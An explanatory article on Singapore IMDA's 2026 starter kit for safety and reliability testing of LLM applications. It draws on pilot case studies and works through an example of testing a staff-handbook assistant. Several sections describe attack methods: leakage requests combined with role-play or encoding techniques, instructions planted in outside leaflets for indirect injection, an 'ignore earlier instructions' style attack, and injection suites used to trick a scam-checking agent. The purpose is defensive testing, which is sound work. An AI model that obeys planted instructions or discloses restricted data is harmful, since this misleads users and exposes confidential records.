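A firm about to release an assistant has to decide which risks to test, how many tests to run and what result is good enough. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for communications and media, published voluntary guidance on these decisions in January 2026. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. An earlier draft left out bias, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*

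The kit has three steps. The developer first chooses the risks that matter for the application and sets a pass mark for each, then runs the tests, and finally uses the results to decide whether to release the application or fix it and retest.

IMDA recommends testing the application's output before its components. Testers send questions to the finished application as a user would and judge only its answers. If the results are poor, they look for the cause by testing one part by itself, or by removing a part and seeing what changes. Component tests are also useful when the output looks fine, because an assistant can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong documents.

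### What 17 organisations tested

Much of the advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed LLM applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how the participants chose and ran their tests. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, so the pilot does not show how secure the applications were.

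Most of the organisations worried about wrong answers. The report lists 15 of the 17 applications under inaccuracy, but only three under security and three under inappropriate disclosure of data. This may be partly because 12 of the 17 served the organisation's own staff.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported for 13 applications. Confidentiality rules sometimes kept testers from seeing real data, the system prompt or even the application. In four cases the application did not record enough of its internal steps for testers to examine them. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total.

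Changi General Hospital tested an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. The obvious test compares the final output with a version approved by a doctor. Softserve, the testing firm, added two tests of the steps in between. One compared the facts the model had extracted from the reports with a correct list. The other used a fixed decision tree to work out what the medical guidelines would recommend for those facts. If a recommendation was wrong, the testers could see whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. Both extra tests ran as Python scripts, with no LLM judge.

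The hospital had past patient records, but people had to annotate them again before a program could use them for testing. General-purpose scores can also suit such an application poorly. AI Verify Foundation notes that a score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, even though a colonoscopy summary can be useless if it leaves out the number of polyps.

### Choosing the risks and the pass marks

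IMDA suggests choosing the risks by listing how people will use the application, then judging how likely and severe each kind of failure would be. It gives the example of a medical chatbot for hospital staff, where data leakage and adversarial prompts "could be less of a concern" because outsiders cannot use it.

That reasoning is risky for an assistant that reads outside documents, as EchoLeak showed, or for one whose users have different access rights. IMDA does advise running a small set of tests even for risks that seem minor.

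Developers should set the pass marks before testing, so that they cannot adjust the marks to fit the results. For severe harms, such as illegal content, IMDA recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures on the known test cases. For other risks, developers can compare the application with a person doing the same job, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. Similar products can be a weak standard, because most of the public applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their system prompts.

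Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. An application tested on all of them could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. The justification is that most users are harmless and no application resists every attack. Agencies must still investigate any single failure of the most serious kinds. A 95% mark is reasonable for mildly embarrassing responses but too low for leaks, as is the 80% mark in Microsoft's RAMPART example.

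IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. With so few prompts, a bad application can pass by chance. For example, an application that fails 10% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing a test with 40 prompts and a pass mark of 95%.

The kit also understates how many tests it takes to find rare failures. It repeats an estimate from the pilot that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 have only about a 63% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000). Raising that chance to 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts.

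### Separate tests for retrieval, leakage and attacks

One incident can involve several risks. Zhou gives the example of a jailbreak that produces both a factual error and a privacy breach, but still recommends a separate set of tests for each risk. IMDA does the same, with different measures for each:

| Risk | Main measures | How to score them | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers from a RAG application | Share of correct answers; share of the needed passages retrieved; groundedness | Exact matching for short answers and document labels; an LLM judge for longer text | Retriever and generator |
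| Data leakage | Share of requests that leak data; number of messages needed; share of legitimate requests refused | Pattern searches for things like ID numbers; an LLM judge or a person for less obvious leaks | System prompt, filters, access controls |
| Adversarial prompts | Attack success rate; ordinary tasks completed with and without an attack | Pattern searches, classifiers, LLM judges or people | Input filter, system prompt, document sources |

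IMDA compares a RAG application to a student in an open-book exam, who may open the wrong chapter or misread the right one. It advises developers to work first on recall, the share of needed passages that the retriever finds. Models are usually good at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they cannot use passages the retriever missed.

For groundedness, IMDA wants every claim to be supported, but one tool it suggests, DeepEval's faithfulness metric, may check only for contradictions. AI Verify Foundation warns that the two measures are very different, so a developer should check which one a tool uses before setting a pass mark.

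The leakage tests include a compliance rate, which measures how often an application tries to disclose something, even if it gets the details wrong. If it agrees to give out a colleague's home address and then invents one, nothing has leaked, but the next attempt may produce the real address. IMDA recommends that most of the requests be for specific records the application can access, and that a smaller number be vague, such as a request for any credit card number.

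When an application leaks data, IMDA's most detailed advice is to run the same requests with and without the system prompt to see whether the prompt's instructions help. A firm with confidential documents would do better to start with the retriever's access controls. IMDA covers these controls only briefly, although it accepts that the best protection is to keep sensitive data out of the application.

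For adversarial prompts, IMDA separates the attacker's goal from the technique. Testers can take the plain requests from the leakage tests and combine each with several techniques, such as role play or encoding. Comparing the results with those from the plain requests shows how much the techniques help the attacker. In the pilot, the testing firm AIDX started with 68 questions about sensitive topics in Southeast Asia, used language models to expand these into 680 prompts, and combined the prompts with ten attack techniques.

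To test for indirect injection, IMDA recommends planting instructions in the application's outside sources, much as OWASP does. IMDA says this should supplement a full security test. The kit uses "red teaming" to mean testing only the application's output, so a team that followed the kit alone could miss an outdated program like the one in Microsoft's video application.

### Why there are public suites for injection but none for leakage

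IMDA recommends no ready-made test suite for leakage, because leakage depends on what an application holds and who may see it. No public suite can contain a firm's pay bands, or the rule that managers may read them and other staff may not. Developers can still borrow the wording of requests and the search patterns from published work. Testers can share collections of some other attacks, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, because the same attack can be tried on a bank's chatbot or a shop's.

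The suites it lists for injection also have limits:

- BIPIA, from Microsoft, combines ordinary requests with instructions planted in outside content such as web pages, and checks whether the application follows them.
- CyberSecEval 4, from Meta, supplies useful injection templates, but its tests change the system prompt. They therefore suit a bare model better than a finished application.
- PINT, from the security company Lakera, tests detectors. It mixes attacks with harmless text that resembles them, to measure both missed attacks and false alarms.

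IMDA suggests adapting attacks from CyberSecEval 4 and PINT. It also recommends adding adaptive attacks, which a model is less likely to have learned to recognise.

The pilot's test of CheckMate combined both approaches. CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service whose agent reads screenshots and web pages to judge whether a message is a scam. An attacker might want it to call a fraudulent message genuine. Advai, a British testing firm, began with 300 samples from PINT and 100 from BIPIA, which gave a quick first view. But neither suite reflects how people write scams on WhatsApp, so Advai also wrote 386 prompts by hand, including doctored content and subtle changes to scam messages. It refined its attacks by studying how CheckMate passes work from one step to the next. IMDA reports that the custom tests were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate, but gives no success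 rates.

Another pilot test shows how a leakage suite in the wrong language could give misleading results. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) describes an internal chatbot that gives a manufacturer's staff product specifications in several languages. Vulcan's testers tried to extract confidential specifications and the system prompt in English and Chinese. According to IMDA, protections that held in English could fail in Chinese. Automated judges were not enough, so people had to review answers that contained specialised terms.

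### A staff-handbook assistant, from risks to release

Suppose the investment firm builds a second assistant to answer staff questions about leave, expenses and benefits. Its index holds the staff handbook, a list of pay bands that only managers may read, and leaflets from outside insurers. It can search these documents but has no other tools. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Inaccuracy is a high risk because someone may act on a wrong answer about sick pay. Leakage is also a high risk because of the pay bands. Adversarial prompts matter because outsiders write the leaflets. The firm runs a short check for undesirable content and doesn't test for bias in decisions, since the assistant makes no decisions about people.

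| What the firm tests | Test cases and their source | Pass mark, set in advance | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 150 questions with agreed answers: 100 from old emails to the personnel team, 50 drafted by a model and checked by that team | At least 95% correct, with no errors on the 30 questions about pay, sickness or dismissal | 138 correct (92%), with 2 errors among the 30 |
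| Questions the handbook does not answer | 40 written by the personnel team | At least 95% declined | 39 declined |
| Leakage | 120 requests for pay bands from accounts without access | No leaks | No leaks |
| Legitimate requests | 60, including managers asking about pay bands | At most 5% refused | 2 refused (3.3%) |
| Direct attacks | The 120 leakage requests, each with 5 attack techniques (600) | No leaks | No leaks |
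| Indirect attacks | 20 leaflets with planted instructions, 10 ordinary questions for each (200) | No instructions followed | 3 followed |
| Undesirable content | 50 prompts adapted from a public suite | No harmful answers | No harmful answers |

The assistant fails the test for correct answers, so the testers run the retriever alone on the 150 questions. The retriever misses the passage with the answer 15 times. Nine of those misses led to wrong answers. In the other six cases, the assistant still answered correctly, perhaps because an older policy had the same figure, so the output tests did not reveal the misses. The generator caused the remaining three wrong answers by misreading the correct passage.

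Most of the missed passages are table rows. The program that splits the handbook into passages has separated the rows from their headings, so a row giving "16 weeks" no longer mentions parental leave. The developers attach the heading to every row and rerun the questions. The retriever now finds 147 of the 150 passages, and the assistant answers 146 questions correctly (97%), including all 30 critical ones.

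Because the firm used these questions to guide the repair, it also tries 50 new ones, and the assistant gets 48 right. That meets the pass mark. The assistant also made no errors on 30 critical questions, but with so few, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as about 10%. The firm therefore has the assistant show the handbook page beside every answer about pay, sickness or dismissal, and name a person to contact.

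The three successful injections are harder to fix. IMDA allows developers to relax a pass mark after testing if they document good reasons, such as another safeguard that limits the harm. The firm keeps its pass mark because an instruction in a leaflet might still produce false advice or a dangerous link, although it could argue that 1.5% is low and that the assistant cannot send emails. It removes the leaflets, checks that the assistant can no longer retrieve them, and releases the assistant with only the handbook and pay bands. This makes the assistant less useful, but it is a stronger fix than asking the model to ignore instructions in leaflets.

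IMDA's three triggers for re-testing are a regular schedule, user feedback and significant changes. The firm could apply them as follows:

- Every three months, it runs 50 of the original questions and all the leakage requests.
- When staff report a wrong answer, it adds that question and similar ones to the test set.
- When it changes the model, system prompt or retriever, it repeats the full set.
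- When the handbook changes, it updates the agreed answers before testing, since the old ones would mark correct answers as wrong.
- Before restoring the leaflets or adding a tool that books leave, it reviews the risks again and writes new tests.

### How much a pass is worth

IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own pass marks, for the good reason that a wrong answer from a medical assistant can do more harm than one from a poetry generator. But a firm under pressure to release a product can choose an easy mark or easy questions. The kit is voluntary, and IMDA does not check results. To judge a claim that an application passed, a customer would need to see the questions, the pass marks, any later changes to them, the number of runs and the remaining failures.

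Outside testing would help, and pilot participants asked for an accreditation system for testing. IMDA hopes that more standard tests will eventually make it possible to compare applications directly. Several of its recommended test suites, including those on Singapore's law and general facts, were still in development when it published version 1.0.

No one has published a comparison of developers who used the kit and developers who didn't. The pilot supports the kit's advice on practical difficulties, such as finding data and calibrating LLM judges, but it can't show that following the three steps reduces failures after release.

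Version 1.0 leaves tests designed for agents to later editions. IMDA refers developers to other guidance, including Singapore's 2026 governance framework for managing the risks of agentic AI. Companies are already testing such products. According to the OECD, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a permanent successor to the pilot, opened in July 2025. One of its case studies, *CityInsights*, concerns a property company's management chatbot that combines RAG with agentic steps. Another, *Jingjai*, covers leakage and adversarial-prompt tests of an insurance assistant for employees, in English, Thai and other languages.

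The missing guidance would matter to the investment firm once its handbook assistant could book leave. The current tests check what the assistant writes, but the firm would also need to check the leave records after each attack, as AgentDojo does with its simulated bank accounts.
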